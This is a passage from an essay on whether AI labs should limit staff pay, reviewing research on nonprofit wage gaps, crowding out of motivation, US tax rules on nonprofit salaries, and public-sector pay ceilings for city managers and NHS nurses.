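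This does not rule out labor donation. Someone who wants to help others probably chooses social work first and an employer second. If social work pays badly because so many people want to do it, then every social worker at a company or a charity is donating labor, and comparing pay within the industry will miss it. But the comparison within an industry is the useful one for an AI lab, which needs to know whether researchers will accept less pay from it than from another AI company.

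### People who change jobs

Surveys do not record everything that makes one worker more valuable than another, so economists can instead follow the same people as they change jobs. Ruhm and Borkoski found that pay rose about 4% for people who left a nonprofit for a for-profit firm and fell about 2% for people who went the other way. They expected the 2% figure to understate the true loss, because people seldom change jobs voluntarily unless the new one pays fairly well.

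*Is Compassion a Good Career Move* (Johnston and Johnston, 2020) uses far better data, combining payroll tax records for all workers in Florida from 2003 to 2012 with each employer's official legal status. It studies nearly 180,000 moves between nonprofits and for-profit firms. Nonprofit staff earned 5.5% less on average. About four fifths of this gap came from the workers themselves, who also tended to earn less elsewhere. The nonprofit employer accounted for a pay difference of only about 1%.

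The effect varied with income. People near the bottom of the pay scale earned about 3% more at a nonprofit, while those at the 95th percentile earned 10% less and those at the 99th earned 7.5% less. Nonprofits therefore have a narrower range of pay. DeVaro and colleagues found that the gap grew with skill in their Californian data, and that nonprofits use less incentive pay. The effect also varied by type of nonprofit. Moving to a legal aid organization lowered pay by 13% and moving to a religious employer by 10%, but hospitals paid the same whether or not they were nonprofits, and nonprofit outpatient clinics paid 4% more.

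Many nonprofit staff do not seem to know that they work for a nonprofit. According to Florida's records, 72% of health care workers were at nonprofit hospitals, but only 43% of workers in a survey said their employer was a nonprofit. People who don't know their employer's legal status can't be accepting lower pay because of it, though they may still care about the patients.

If AI researchers behaved like the highest earners in Florida, a nonprofit lab could pay $900,000 where a company paid $1 million, but it could not pay $300,000. However, the Florida figures are averages that include people who changed jobs for a shorter commute or a better boss, and a few people give up far more pay. Hirsch and colleagues recount that when leading New York law firms started new lawyers at $80,000, the American Civil Liberties Union paid $25,000.

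Even that comparison is open to dispute, because the lawyers who took $25,000 might not have had an offer of $80,000. Two economists disagreed on the same question. Burton Weisbrod found in 1983 that American public interest lawyers earned 20% less than lawyers in private practice, knew it, and expected the gap to last. He concluded that they had different preferences from lawyers in private practice. In 1988, John Goddeeris reanalyzed Weisbrod's data and concluded that the public interest lawyers would have earned no more in private practice.

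### How many committed people there are

Whether a nonprofit can pay less also depends on how many people it needs. Suppose 100 engineers can do a job, but only 20 of them would take 20% less to work on a cause they believe in. A nonprofit with 15 jobs can fill them all at the lower wage. One with 50 jobs has to hire at least 30 engineers at the full market wage, and if it pays everyone in the same job equally, the committed 20 get the full wage too. Hirsch and colleagues cite a 2015 study by the economist Daniel Jones as evidence for this. Using the 2000 census, Jones found that nonprofits paid substantially less than other employers where nonprofits provided a small share of an industry's local jobs, and found no gap where they provided a large share.

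Something similar seems to have happened in Britain, where government reforms led to rapid growth in the voluntary sector. Rutherford's (2011) doctoral thesis, *Where is the Warm Glow*, used employment data from 1997 to 2007 and found some evidence that men earned less in the voluntary sector, but the difference shrank as the sector grew. This is a problem for any AI lab that grows from a few dozen believers to thousands of staff. Pay that worked at the beginning will eventually be too low to fill the jobs, and a lab that refuses to raise it will stay small.

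Temple University's *Do Nonprofit CEOs Donate Labor* (2025) examines what happened when American states raised their minimum wages, which increased nonprofits' labor costs. Many chief executives took pay cuts, and the cuts were larger for those the researchers expected to believe more strongly in the cause. The executives may have volunteered for the cuts, or boards may have cut the pay of committed executives the most because those executives were the least likely to leave.

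### Unpaid overtime in Britain

Unpaid overtime is a more direct form of labor donation than accepting a lower wage. *How Important is Pro-social Behaviour in the Delivery of Public Services*, by Gregg, Grout and colleagues, measured it among British workers in health, social care and education. The study counted government employers as nonprofits, so many of its nonprofit workers were state school teachers or National Health Service staff. After allowing for differences between people and jobs, it found that nonprofit workers were 12 percentage points more likely than for-profit workers to do unpaid overtime. Among workers who did unpaid overtime, those in nonprofits did about 15% more, based on the hours in Public Finance's *Public service ethos generates hours of unpaid work* (2008). The total came to 120 million hours a year, equal to the work of 60,000 extra people.

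People can work unpaid overtime for selfish reasons. A junior employee may stay late in the hope of promotion, or because everyone else does. If the workplace caused the difference, people would do more unpaid overtime after joining a nonprofit and less after leaving one. In the 2011 journal version, Gregg and colleagues reported no such change in whether people did unpaid overtime or how much they did. Instead, people who already worked unpaid hours at for-profit firms were more likely to move to nonprofits, and people at nonprofits who worked no unpaid hours were more likely to leave.

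This is good evidence of a selection effect, which arose without any special limit on pay. It also suggests that past behavior is a useful sign of commitment, which an employer could look for directly. An AI lab might ask whether an applicant has ever done unpaid safety work. Long hours alone would reveal less at a lab than in a care home, since people also work late on AI out of ambition or fascination.

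Unpaid hours also affect the wage comparisons. Someone who earns £500 for a 40-hour week makes £12.50 an hour, but only £11.11 if they work another five hours unpaid. When Rutherford allowed for unpaid overtime in British health and social work, he found a voluntary sector pay discount for women that had not appeared before he made the adjustment.

### What people give up after reading a mission message

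In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) used experiments on two online job markets to test whether workers ask for less money when they learn about an employer's social responsibility. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, she asked 434 people for the lowest payment, up to 30 cents, that they would accept for a one-minute task. She then drew a payment at random and gave the task only to those who had said they would accept that amount, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. People who had read about the employer's charitable giving asked for 14.0 cents on average, compared with 15.8 cents for the others. The difference was only marginally significant, but it was much larger among workers with perfect approval ratings. These workers asked for about 7 cents more than other workers without the message, and the message removed about 6 cents of that difference.

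In Burbano's other experiment, a real start-up advertised two data entry jobs on Elance, a site for freelancers. Applicants who read that the company wanted to benefit the community and the environment bid $73 on average, compared with $131 for the others. Only 79 people took part, and a few very high bids account for some of the difference. When Burbano removed the highest and lowest 2% of bids, the difference fell from $58 to $33.

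Workers may accept these discounts without any interest in the cause. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, people who asked for less tended to be those who saw the charity program as a sign that the employer would treat them fairly. Even a purely selfish freelancer would work for less if the client seemed unlikely to cheat them. For the same reason, people who don't care much about AI safety may accept lower pay at a lab with a reputation for responsibility.

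Neither experiment varied what the employer offered. Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, varied both pay and message. They set up a real data entry firm, advertised in 12 American cities, and sent job descriptions to the 1,103 people who replied. The descriptions offered either $11 or $15 an hour, and about half included four extra sentences saying that the firm served some charitable clients at cost. The table shows the share who then applied.

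| | $11 an hour | $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letter | 30.1% | 40.8% |
| Letter with charitable message | 38.2% | 49.4% |

The message raised applications by 8.1 percentage points at the lower wage and 8.6 at the higher one. If better pay put off people who cared about the charitable work, the message should have raised applications less at $15, and it did not. The firm then hired 170 applicants to describe street photographs. Those who had received the charitable message needed about 15% less time per photograph, and those who had been offered $15 were more accurate. High pay and the message together improved recruits' speed by more than the sum of their separate effects. Hedblom and colleagues concluded that money and a social purpose reinforce each other in recruitment.

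On alternate days, every worker saw a reminder that the day's client was a nonprofit helping poor children get an education. On those days, active working time per photograph fell by 24% and idle time between photographs fell by 42%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

The results support paying well and explaining the mission clearly, at least for clerical work at ordinary wages. They don't show whether the extra applicants would have defended the charitable work if it had cost the firm money, which is closer to what an AI lab needs from its staff.

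A charitable message can also make people behave worse. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2017) employed more than 3,000 people and found that 20% more of them acted against the firm's interests when it presented itself as socially responsible. They attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done something good allow themselves to do something bad. Staff at a lab founded for safety could likewise excuse a skipped test because they are sure they work for the responsible company, though this is a guess from a very different kind of job. A compensation limit might strengthen the feeling, since people who have given up money for a cause have another reason to think well of themselves.

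### What American law lets a nonprofit pay

Nobody owns an American nonprofit, so it cannot give its staff shares. This alone means it can offer far less pay than a company like Anthropic. Further rules apply to its cash pay.

The oldest rule is that pay must be reasonable, meaning roughly what similar organizations would pay for similar work in similar circumstances. It prevents managers from taking a charity's surplus as a huge salary. According to Johnston and Johnston, a manager whom the Internal Revenue Service judges to be overpaid must return the excess with interest and pay a 25% tax on it, and the board members who approved the pay owe 10%. A manager who received $400,000 too much would have to return it with interest and pay $100,000 in tax.

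The rule leaves room for a nonprofit lab to pay AI researchers high salaries. Boards may use what companies pay as a comparison, so a lab could defend a salary of several million dollars by documenting rival offers. OpenAI paid at least one researcher well over $1 million a year while it was still a nonprofit. The rule also applies mainly to people with substantial influence over the organization, so it may not cover a researcher who doesn't help run the lab.

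It may still hold pay down indirectly. Johnston and Johnston suggest that boards agree to lower salaries because they cannot be sure what the tax authorities will consider reasonable, and that this could explain the 10% gap for high earners. They also suggest that managers accept lower pay in return for control over what the organization does. Their data can't separate the two explanations.

In 2017 Congress added a more mechanical limit, a 21% tax that nonprofits must pay on any salary above $1 million, with an exception for doctors' pay for medical work. At first the tax applied only to the five best-paid employees and anyone who had previously been among them. A law of July 2025 extended it to all employees for tax years beginning after 2025. A nonprofit lab that pays a researcher $3 million now owes $420,000 in tax. Matching an offer of $20 million would cost it almost $24 million, including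 the tax.

The 2017 version of the rule roughly matched the treatment of publicly traded companies, which cannot deduct from their taxable profit any pay above $1 million for a small group of top employees. No company faces a similar cost for its ordinary researchers, so the 2025 extension puts nonprofits at a disadvantage in hiring the researchers AI labs compete for. Most nonprofits will file their first returns under the wider rule in 2027, and it is too early to measure its effect on pay.

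In 2012, Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York issued Executive Order 38, which led state agencies to forbid many service providers from spending more than $199,000 a year of state money on any one executive. The agencies also tried to penalize some providers that paid executives more than this from other sources, but in 2018 the state's highest court struck down that part and upheld the limit on state money. A provider with generous private donors could therefore keep paying more. A government or foundation that funds AI safety research could attach a similar condition to its grants, but recipients with other funding could still pay more.

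These rules don't forbid a nonprofit from hiring a top researcher, but because it can't offer shares and large salaries are taxed, it has to rely on people who will accept much less than a company would pay. Some of the most committed people may refuse so that they can donate more. *Altruism and Occupational Choice* (Morduch and Szafarz, 2019) analyzes the choice facing a worker who wants to do good and can either work for a nonprofit or take a better-paid job and donate part of the pay. A researcher with offers of $1 million from a nonprofit and $5 million from a company could take the second and give away the difference, which would pay for several other safety researchers. This makes sense only if the donations do more good than the researcher's work for the company does harm, which might not be true at a careless AI company.

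## Experiments on whether money crowds out motivation

Hiring and wage records show who takes which job, but not whether pay changes people afterward. An advocate of compensation limits could argue that high pay crowds out motivation, so a researcher who joins a lab because AI is dangerous will care less about the danger after several years of very high pay.

### Where the idea comes from

The classic example is blood donation. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), Richard Titmuss, a British social researcher, argued that paying people for their blood might drive away those who gave it to help others. He also worried about the quality of the blood, since paid donors have a reason to hide illnesses. Most economists were skeptical.

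In 1971 the psychologist Edward Deci had college students play with a puzzle called Soma in three sessions. In the second session he paid one group $1 for each puzzle they solved in time and the other group nothing. In the third session nobody could earn anything, and the group that had been paid spent less time on the puzzle. *Pay Enough* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998) recounts the usual explanation, which is that people infer their motives partly by watching their own behavior, as an outsider would, so someone who has solved puzzles for money concludes that money was the reason and loses interest when it stops.

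Bénabou and Tirole proposed a different explanation in 2006, based on reputation. People do good partly to be seen as good, and payment makes their motives harder to judge. Suppose looking generous is worth $20 to a blood donor. Without payment, everyone who gives looks generous, and the donor gets the full $20. If the blood bank pays $7, and onlookers then think half the donors want the cash, the donor's reputation is worth only $10. The donor gains $7, loses $10 and may stay at home. A payment of $50 would more than cover the loss of the full $20.

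Their account could apply to salaries as well as to payments for blood. People in the field know that AI labs pay millions, so working at one is weak evidence of concern for safety. A lab that paid visibly less would give its staff a better reputation for commitment, which some people would want. But a limit would then attract people who only want to look committed as well as people who are.

### Small payments and large ones

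An experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini helped persuade economists to take crowding out seriously. They gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 45 minutes to answer 50 questions from a university entrance test. Every student received 60 shekels for turning up. One group of 40 earned nothing more, and the other three groups earned an extra 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer.

| Payment per correct answer | Average correct answers |
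|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.4 |
| 0.1 shekel | 23.1 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 |

The students offered 0.1 shekel did worst, though the gap between them and the unpaid group is significant only at the 10% level. Most of the gap comes from a few students who barely tried. Eleven students in the 0.1 shekel group gave fewer than 16 correct answers, compared with six in the unpaid group. Among the rest, the 0.1 shekel group averaged 30.7 and the unpaid group 33.1, a difference that could easily be chance.

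In a second experiment, 90 pairs of high-school students collected money for charity from door to door. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average. Pairs promised a reward equal to 1% of their collection averaged 154, and those promised 10% averaged 219. Even the ten best pairs in the 1% group collected much less than the ten best unpaid pairs, so the loss of effort went beyond a few pairs.

At 0.1 shekel per correct answer, a student with a perfect score would have added 5 shekels to the 60 already promised. Gneezy and Rustichini think that such a small offer makes people see the task as a bad business deal. Among students offered money for correct answers, larger amounts never reduced performance. AI researchers are highly paid, so these results give little reason to fear that their pay reduces their effort. The results are more relevant to small rewards inside a lab, where a token bonus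 for reporting a safety fault might bring in fewer reports than no bonus.

In later laboratory work, Dessi and Rustichini (2011) found that strong monetary incentives did not crowd out people's own motivation, but could lead people to put in too much effort when that motivation was already very high. An AI lab might cause the same problem by offering a bonus for finishing a model on time to engineers who already badly want to finish it.

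### Blood donors

Mellström and Johannesson, in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, were the first to test Titmuss's idea on real prospective donors. They asked 262 students in Gothenburg who were not yet blood donors to take the health examination Sweden requires of new donors. They offered one group nothing, a second group 50 kronor (about $7), and a third group the choice of keeping the 50 kronor or giving it to a children's cancer charity.

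Overall, 43% agreed without payment, 33% with payment, and 44% with the charity option. None of these differences was statistically significant. About a third of men agreed whatever the offer. Among women, 52% agreed without payment, 30% for 50 kronor, and 53% when they could give the money to charity. People usually cite the drop among women, which fits Bénabou and Tirole's account because a donor who can give the money away keeps a generous reputation. But Mellström and Johannesson had no hypothesis about gender beforehand and had not designed the study to compare men and women, so the result needed confirmation from larger trials.

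In the larger trials, by contrast, rewards increased blood donations. *Will There Be Blood?* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2012) used records from nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and a field experiment. It found that more valuable rewards increased donations further. The share of donors turned away as ineligible did not rise, which counts against Titmuss's worry that payment would lower blood quality. *Rewarding Altruism*, by the same researchers, reported a separate experiment with nearly 100,000 people. Rewards again raised donations, and people who were offered them also brought others along. Donations dipped briefly after the offer ended.

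These trials mostly contradict the claim that paying donors reduces the supply of blood. The claim may still be partly true in Sweden, where the law forbids paying donors and an offer of cash may have looked odd. Marginal Revolution's *Rewarding Altruism* (2011), a commentary on the American research, describes one result that does look like crowding out. People who received a surprise gift card after giving blood were less likely to give again. They had already given out of generosity, and the card may have made the donation feel like a transaction.

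A substantial part of the increase at American drives with rewards came from donors who left neighboring drives without them, so the total supply of blood rose by less than the results at any one drive suggest. Likewise, some of the researchers a lab gains by raising pay would otherwise have done similar work at another lab.

### Hairdressers in Lusaka

Two of the economists behind the Zambian recruitment experiment had earlier tested incentives on people already doing a job with a social purpose. In *No margin, no mission?*, Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack (2014) worked with a public health organization in Lusaka that trained hairdressers and barbers to explain HIV prevention to customers and sell them female condoms. They randomly assigned the city's salons, by neighborhood, to four groups. One group worked as volunteers, one kept 10% of the price of each pack, one kept 90%, and one got no money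 but received a star for each sale on a paper thermometer hung in the salon.

The researchers estimate that if every hairdresser had worked on the same terms for the year, they would have sold 10,732 condoms as volunteers, 12,006 on the 10% margin, 12,562 on the 90% margin and 23,102 for stars. To test whether the thermometer raised sales simply by advertising the condoms, the researchers hung similar ones in other salons, with stars that showed average sales in the area, and found no effect.

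The payments had little effect because they were so small. A pack sold for about 10 cents and the average hairdresser restocked nine packs in the year, so even the 90% margin was worth less than a dollar. The payments did seem to work for the poorest hairdressers.

The experiment also measured motivation. During training, each hairdresser received about $2.50 and could give any part of it to a hospice for HIV patients. Those who gave more than the median sold 51% more condoms than the average volunteer and responded more strongly to the financial margins. If payment crowded out motivation, it should have discouraged the people who cared most. Instead, money and concern for the cause reinforced each other in Lusaka, much as they did for the data entry workers whom Hedblom and colleagues hired. Both experiments involved small sums, and nobody had to choose between the money and the cause.

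### A dispute over 128 experiments

Psychologists have run far more experiments on crowding out than economists have. Rival meta-analyses, which each combine many studies into one estimate, have reached opposite conclusions. *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 2001) is a meta-analysis of studies from 1971 to 1996. Most resemble the Soma experiment, in that people do something interesting, some of them receive a reward, and the researcher then watches what they choose to do after the rewards stop.

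The effect size, *d*, is the rewarded group's average minus the unrewarded group's, divided by the standard deviation. A *d* of −0.40 means the average rewarded person showed less interest afterward than about 66% of the unrewarded group.

| Kind of reward | Studies | Effect on later free choice (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 21 | +0.33 |
| Reward that came as a surprise | 9 | +0.01 |
| Reward not tied to the task | 7 | −0.14 |
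| Reward for working on the task | 55 | −0.40 |
| Reward for finishing the task | 19 | −0.44 |
| Reward for doing well | 32 | −0.28 |

The −0.14 effect for rewards not tied to the task is not statistically significant. Its margin of error runs from −0.39 to +0.11, so the seven studies are consistent with a modest loss of motivation or none. The loss was much larger (−0.88) in six studies that rewarded people for doing well and gave some of them less than the full amount, as most bonus schemes outside the laboratory do. Disappointment at a poor result probably accounts for some of this effect, since the comparison groups got no feedback.

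In *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, Cameron and Pierce (1996) defended their earlier meta-analysis of about 100 studies, in which rewards did harm only under narrow, easily avoided conditions. Deci and colleagues replied that the meta-analysis had mixed boring tasks with interesting ones and had counted some measurements taken while people could still earn the reward. In *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001) raised similar objections to a later analysis by Cameron's group. Both sides agree that a reward tied to an interesting task can reduce interest in it afterward.

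The implications for workplaces are less certain. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, a review comparing the psychologists' work with the economists', notes that virtually all the psychological studies used simple tasks, such as puzzles or drawing, and many used preschool children. Deci and colleagues found that rewards for taking part had half as large an effect on college students as on children. The psychologists also measured behavior after the rewards had ended, whereas an AI lab keeps paying its staff.

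### Pay for a task and the level of pay

Nearly all of these experiments tested contingent pay, such as a set amount per answer for the students or per pack for the hairdressers. A compensation limit, by contrast, mostly changes the level of pay. A researcher with a $3 million salary is paid the same whether or not this week's work goes well, and cutting the salary to $1 million doesn't change which tasks bring in money.

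The research on contingent pay therefore gives little support for a salary cap. Gneezy and Rustichini, summarizing the early psychological studies, note that a fixed payment did not reduce motivation. A lab worried about crowding out has better reason to limit bonuses, especially for work its researchers already enjoy. Equity falls between a salary and a bonus. Its value depends on the company's share price, but few employees can move that price by their own work, so equity may feel more like a salary day to day.

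### Doubling teachers' salaries

A 2005 law in Indonesia provided a direct test of the effect of pay levels by doubling the base salary of civil service teachers who obtained a certificate. The government had planned to require a demanding examination, but teachers' associations objected, and almost any teacher who submitted a portfolio of teaching materials could get the certificate, so the raise was in effect unconditional. It moved teachers from the middle of the graduate salary distribution to the 90th percentile.

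The government could not afford to pay everyone at once, so most teachers had to wait several years. For *Double for nothing?*, De Ree, Muralidharan and colleagues (2018) chose 120 of 360 schools at random in 2009, and the government let every eligible teacher in those schools skip the wait. Two years later, 72% of these teachers were receiving the extra money, compared with 18% of similar teachers in the other schools.

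The teachers were 28% more likely to be satisfied with their income and 27% less likely to report financial problems, and fewer of them had a second job. But they did no better than other teachers on tests of their subject knowledge, and their reported attendance showed no consistent improvement. Pupils in the chosen schools learned no more than pupils elsewhere, with average test scores 0.005 standard deviations lower after two years and 0.01 higher after three.

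De Ree and colleagues emphasize that the result rules out even a small benefit to pupils' scores. It also rules out a fall of more than about 0.05 standard deviations. If a large raise had made teachers care noticeably less about teaching, their pupils' scores would probably have fallen measurably. So the best experiment on the level of pay found neither the extra effort the government had hoped for nor the loss of commitment that crowding out would cause.

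However, teachers in the other schools knew that their own raise was coming, so the experiment measured the effect of getting it two or three years early. If the prospect of more money changes people, it would have changed both groups. The raise was also tiny by the standards of AI labs. And because few Indonesian teachers leave or lose their jobs, the experiment could not show how higher pay changes who becomes a teacher, which is the way a better salary helped in the Mexican experiment.

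Pay cuts may have a stronger effect than raises. De Ree and colleagues cite a study of police in New Jersey, whose performance fell when arbitrators awarded them less than their union had asked for. Their explanation is that people judge their pay against what they expected, and that disappointment reduces effort more than a pleasant surprise increases it. A lab that set modest pay from the start would avoid this problem, but one that capped the pay of people used to more would risk reducing the effort of those who stayed.

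De Ree and colleagues also mention a counterexample, Henry Ford's five-dollar day, which roughly doubled his workers' wages and sharply raised their productivity. Economists often explain such cases by workers' fear of losing a well-paid job, which Indonesian civil servants had little reason to feel. AI researchers lack that job security, so very high pay might make them work harder but also make them slower to contradict a manager who wants to release a product.

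### Money and belief

Money could also damage a mission by leading people who still care about safety to misjudge what is safe, and this would not show up as lower effort.

Early psychological experiments suggest a link between pay and belief. According to Gneezy and Rustichini's summary, people who did a dull task for too little reward came to like it more. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance offers one explanation. People who notice that they are doing something tedious for almost nothing feel a conflict, and can resolve it by deciding that the task is attractive.

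If this carries over to working life, a compensation limit would strengthen staff's belief in their lab's work, because those who had turned down millions would have a motive to decide that the work was worth the sacrifice. That could help them hold on to the mission, but it could equally make them slow to accept that the lab was doing harm, since accepting it would mean they had given up the money for nothing.

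An employee with valuable shares is under a different pressure. If the safety tests on a new model are ambiguous, the employee can keep both the money and a clear conscience by deciding that the model is safe. Deciding that it is dangerous means giving up one of them. The theory predicts that some employees will lean towards judging the model safe without noticing that they are doing so. This is an inference from experiments on simple tasks, and judging an AI model is very different from deciding whether a puzzle is fun.

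Staff with shares would also lose money in a disaster, but having money at stake does not guarantee good judgment. Gneezy and Rustichini asked 53 other students to decide whether to pay someone taking the Haifa test. The students would earn 1 shekel for each correct answer and could give 0.1 shekel of it to the test-taker. 46 of them chose to pay, which turned out to produce worse results than paying nothing.

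The Indonesian reform is an example of a convenient belief that guided policy. Official reports repeatedly said that the raise, which cost more than 5% of the national budget, would make teachers work harder. De Ree and colleagues point out that politicians did not have to believe this, because they needed a public reason for a raise that would win the unions' support. Some probably did believe it.

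Outsiders have the same difficulty with a lab whose staff call its product safe. Interviews meant to catch insincere candidates would not help, because someone who has persuaded themselves believes what they say. A lab could decide which test results would block a release before anyone has seen the results, or leave the release decision to people who own no shares. A promise to give the shares away doesn't remove the pressure, since a higher share price means more money for the causes the employee wants to support.

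## Pay ceilings and compression in government service

Indonesian teachers rarely leave their jobs, so doubling their pay could not show how many people a low salary drives away. Many government employees in richer countries have good jobs available elsewhere, and their employers often hold pay down by rule or under public pressure. Economists have studied the effects of this in the American federal government, Californian cities and England's National Health Service.

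### The federal ceiling

Most American federal civilian staff earn a salary from the General Schedule, a scale with 15 grades and ten steps in each grade. An agency assigns each job a grade, and employees then climb the steps, mostly by staying. This is level-based pay, the system Anthropic uses, with a pay cap on top. Staff receive a basic rate plus a percentage that depends on where they work, and by law the total cannot exceed Level IV of the Executive Schedule, a separate scale for senior political appointees. For 2026 that rate is $197,200, according to OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX*. (OPM is the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency.)

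The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW*, which covers its staff in Dallas, shows how the ceiling works. In grade 15, each step pays about $5,400 more than the last, up to $193,005 at step seven. Steps eight, nine and ten all pay the ceiling of $197,200. Without it, step ten would pay about $209,000. More steps reach the ceiling in cities with a higher locality pay percentage, so it limits pay most where private employers pay the most.

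A pay limit can also become stricter without anyone deciding to tighten it, if market pay rises faster than the limit. Under a 1990 law, General Schedule salaries are supposed to follow private wages, but politicians have usually chosen smaller raises. The Congressional Budget Office's *Comparing the Compensation of Federal and Private-Sector Employees in 2022* (2024) reports that staff received the full raise in only two years between 2016 and 2022. For 2026 they received 1%, and locality pay percentages stayed at 2025 levels, according to OPM's *January 2026 Pay Adjustments*. Pay for the most sought-after AI researchers can change much faster than ordinary wages, so a cap that seems generous when a lab adopts it could be severe two years later.

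### Federal and private pay by education

The Congressional Budget Office compared federal staff with private-sector employees who were similar in education, occupation, experience, location, employer size and other characteristics. The table gives average hourly pay in 2022.

| Highest education | Federal wage | Private wage | Difference in wages | Difference in wages plus benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
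| High school or less | $33.90 | $28.90 | +17% | +40% |
| Some college | $37.20 | $33.10 | +12% | +38% |
| Bachelor's degree | $45.40 | $50.60 | −10% | +5% |
| Master's degree | $51.40 | $61.80 | −17% | −4% |
| Doctorate or professional degree | $62.30 | $87.40 | −29% | −22% |

Federal benefits, especially pensions, are much more generous than private ones for people with little education. For people with doctorates or professional degrees, the government spends about as much on benefits as private employers do, so benefits don't make up for the lower federal wages.

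Underpaid government employees are mostly people who could earn a great deal elsewhere. The median federal employee with a bachelor's degree earned more than the median private counterpart, but the federal average was 10% lower because some graduates in private firms earned far more than anyone with their education could earn in government. Among managers, the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of wages was 44% narrower in government.

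This compression did not save money overall. The government would have spent 5% less if it had matched private wages and benefits at every level of education, because its overpayments to some staff exceeded its underpayments to others.

The comparison leaves out stock options, which some private employees receive, and cannot account for ability or motivation. Its result also depends on comparing federal agencies with large private firms, which pay more than small ones. Without the adjustment for firm size, the average federal wage would be 4% below the private one instead of 10%. Policymakers also use a comparison based on Bureau of Labor Statistics data, according to Government Executive's *A CBO report raises new questions about Biden’s 2% pay raise plan* (2024). That approach compares similar jobs instead of similar people, which can make federal pay look much worse. The Congressional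 Budget Office suspects that such comparisons match federal staff with more experienced private workers, because people reach senior positions faster in government.

### Who enters and who leaves

The gap in top pay between government and private employers opened up over several decades. Katz and Krueger found in *Changes in the Structure of Wages in the Public and Private Sectors* that the premium private employers paid college graduates over high school leavers grew during the 1980s, while the premium in government stayed fairly stable.

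The economist George Borjas found in *The Wage Structure and the Sorting of Workers into the Public Sector* (2002) that as pay differences widened in the private sector but not in government, highly skilled workers became more likely to end up in the private sector. Governments found it harder to attract and keep them.

The joining rule, which compares pay plus motivation with the outside offer, explains why. Suppose an agency pays clerks $50,000 and engineers $90,000, while private firms pay them $48,000 and $95,000. An engineer who values public service at $10,000 a year will work for the agency, and so will a clerk who doesn't care about public service. If private pay for engineers then rises to $120,000, the engineer leaves and the clerk stays. Although the agency has changed nothing, its remaining staff are less skilled and, on average, less committed.

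Borjas's evidence covers changes over time, so it is harder to explain by a fixed difference between people who like government work and people who don't. But the jobs themselves and other things also changed over those decades, and nobody assigned the pay scales at random. The studies of California and England come closer to an experiment.

### City managers in California

In July 2010 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that Bell, a Californian city of 35,000 people, was paying its city manager $800,000 a year. A city manager is the administrator an elected council hires to run the city, and is usually its best-paid employee. The state's controller responded by requiring every city to report its salaries, which were published online that October. The rule set no maximum, but it exposed high salaries to public anger.

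Mas (2017), in *Does Transparency Lead to Pay Compression?*, compared managers' pay in the roughly 60% of cities that had already made it public with pay in the cities that had not. Disclosure lowered pay by about 7% on average, mostly through cuts rather than smaller raises, and raised managers' quit rate by 75%.

Mas (2014), an earlier version of the paper, reports that pay in the two groups of cities had grown at similar rates before 2010. Pay in Arizona cities, which had no such rule, followed the same path as in the Californian cities that had already disclosed, so the recession is an unlikely explanation. Total payroll did not fall faster in the newly disclosing cities, which suggests that they were not simply shorter of money.

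In the three years before the rule, about 20% of the newly disclosing cities had a manager who quit or retired. Disclosure raised this figure by about 15 percentage points. In the 2014 estimates, each 1% cut in pay raised quits by about 9%, while the earlier studies that Mas cites found increases of 2% at most. He concludes that many managers were already earning little more than they could get elsewhere, so a small cut was enough to make them leave.

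Some managers may instead have left because the cut angered them. Mas accepts that resentment could explain part of the result in California, and in his study of New Jersey police, performance fell after a disappointing pay award. An AI lab that cut the pay of existing staff would face both reactions. Even so, most managers stayed, and their pay fell by about 8%.

Managers whose salaries were high for a city of their size and income lost no more than other managers, so the cuts did not correct excessive pay. Councils seem to have cut salaries because they looked high to the public, whatever the market rate for the job. A lab that adopted a limit because huge salaries look bad could make the same mistake. The study did not measure whether the cities were worse run afterward, and most of the managers who left for similar jobs presumably did useful work in other cities.

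### Nurses in England

The English evidence includes the quality of the work. A single national body reviews the pay of more than a quarter of a million National Health Service nurses, and their wages vary little from place to place, while private wages vary a lot. So a nurse's salary compares well with pay for other local jobs in Newcastle, in the north-east, and badly in London.

*Can pay regulation kill?* (Propper and Van Reenen, 2010) used this difference to study how outside pay affects hospitals. The hospitals had the same employer and almost the same pay scale, but their nurses had very different outside options. The study tracked changes in local private wages and in the performance of more than 100 hospitals over six years. A 10% higher outside wage was associated with 7% more deaths among patients admitted with emergency heart attacks. If 200 of every 1,000 such patients would otherwise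 have died, that would mean 14 more deaths.

Propper and Van Reenen (2008) describes how this probably happened. Where outside wages were high, hospitals had more vacancies, higher turnover and fewer qualified nurses, and they treated fewer patients per staff member. They filled the gaps with temporary agency nurses, whom they could pay more than the national scale allowed. These nurses often had less training and experience and did not know the hospital. Hospitals that relied on them more had higher death rates. The paper is a summary for general readers, based on an earlier version of the study with a slightly smaller estimate.

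Outside wages were not randomly assigned, so something else about prosperous areas could have caused the deaths. But patients in many of these areas were healthier than average, and the hospitals' finances did not explain the result. Private firms that could adjust pay to local conditions showed none of these effects, which is good evidence that the fixed pay scale was responsible.

National pay also increased total deaths across the health service, so any benefit to hospitals in low-wage areas did not make up for the harm elsewhere. This is probably because a hospital that already has enough good applicants gains little from becoming a more attractive employer, while losing a few more nurses does serious harm to a hospital that is already short of them.

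Many nurses are probably as committed to their patients as AI staff are to safety, but their commitment did not prevent the shortages. The nurses who left did no harm in their new jobs, so the damage came entirely from the loss of their work.

A lab that could not pay its own researchers the market rate might hire expensive contractors, much as hospitals hire agency nurses, or buy a small company to get its staff. It would then spend the money anyway, on people who knew less about its systems and might care less about its mission.

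### Which staff a lab would lose

A lab with a narrow pay scale would mainly lose the people its competitors want most. If it paid both senior researchers and senior recruiters $600,000, it might get hundreds of good applicants for the recruiting jobs and very few for the research jobs.

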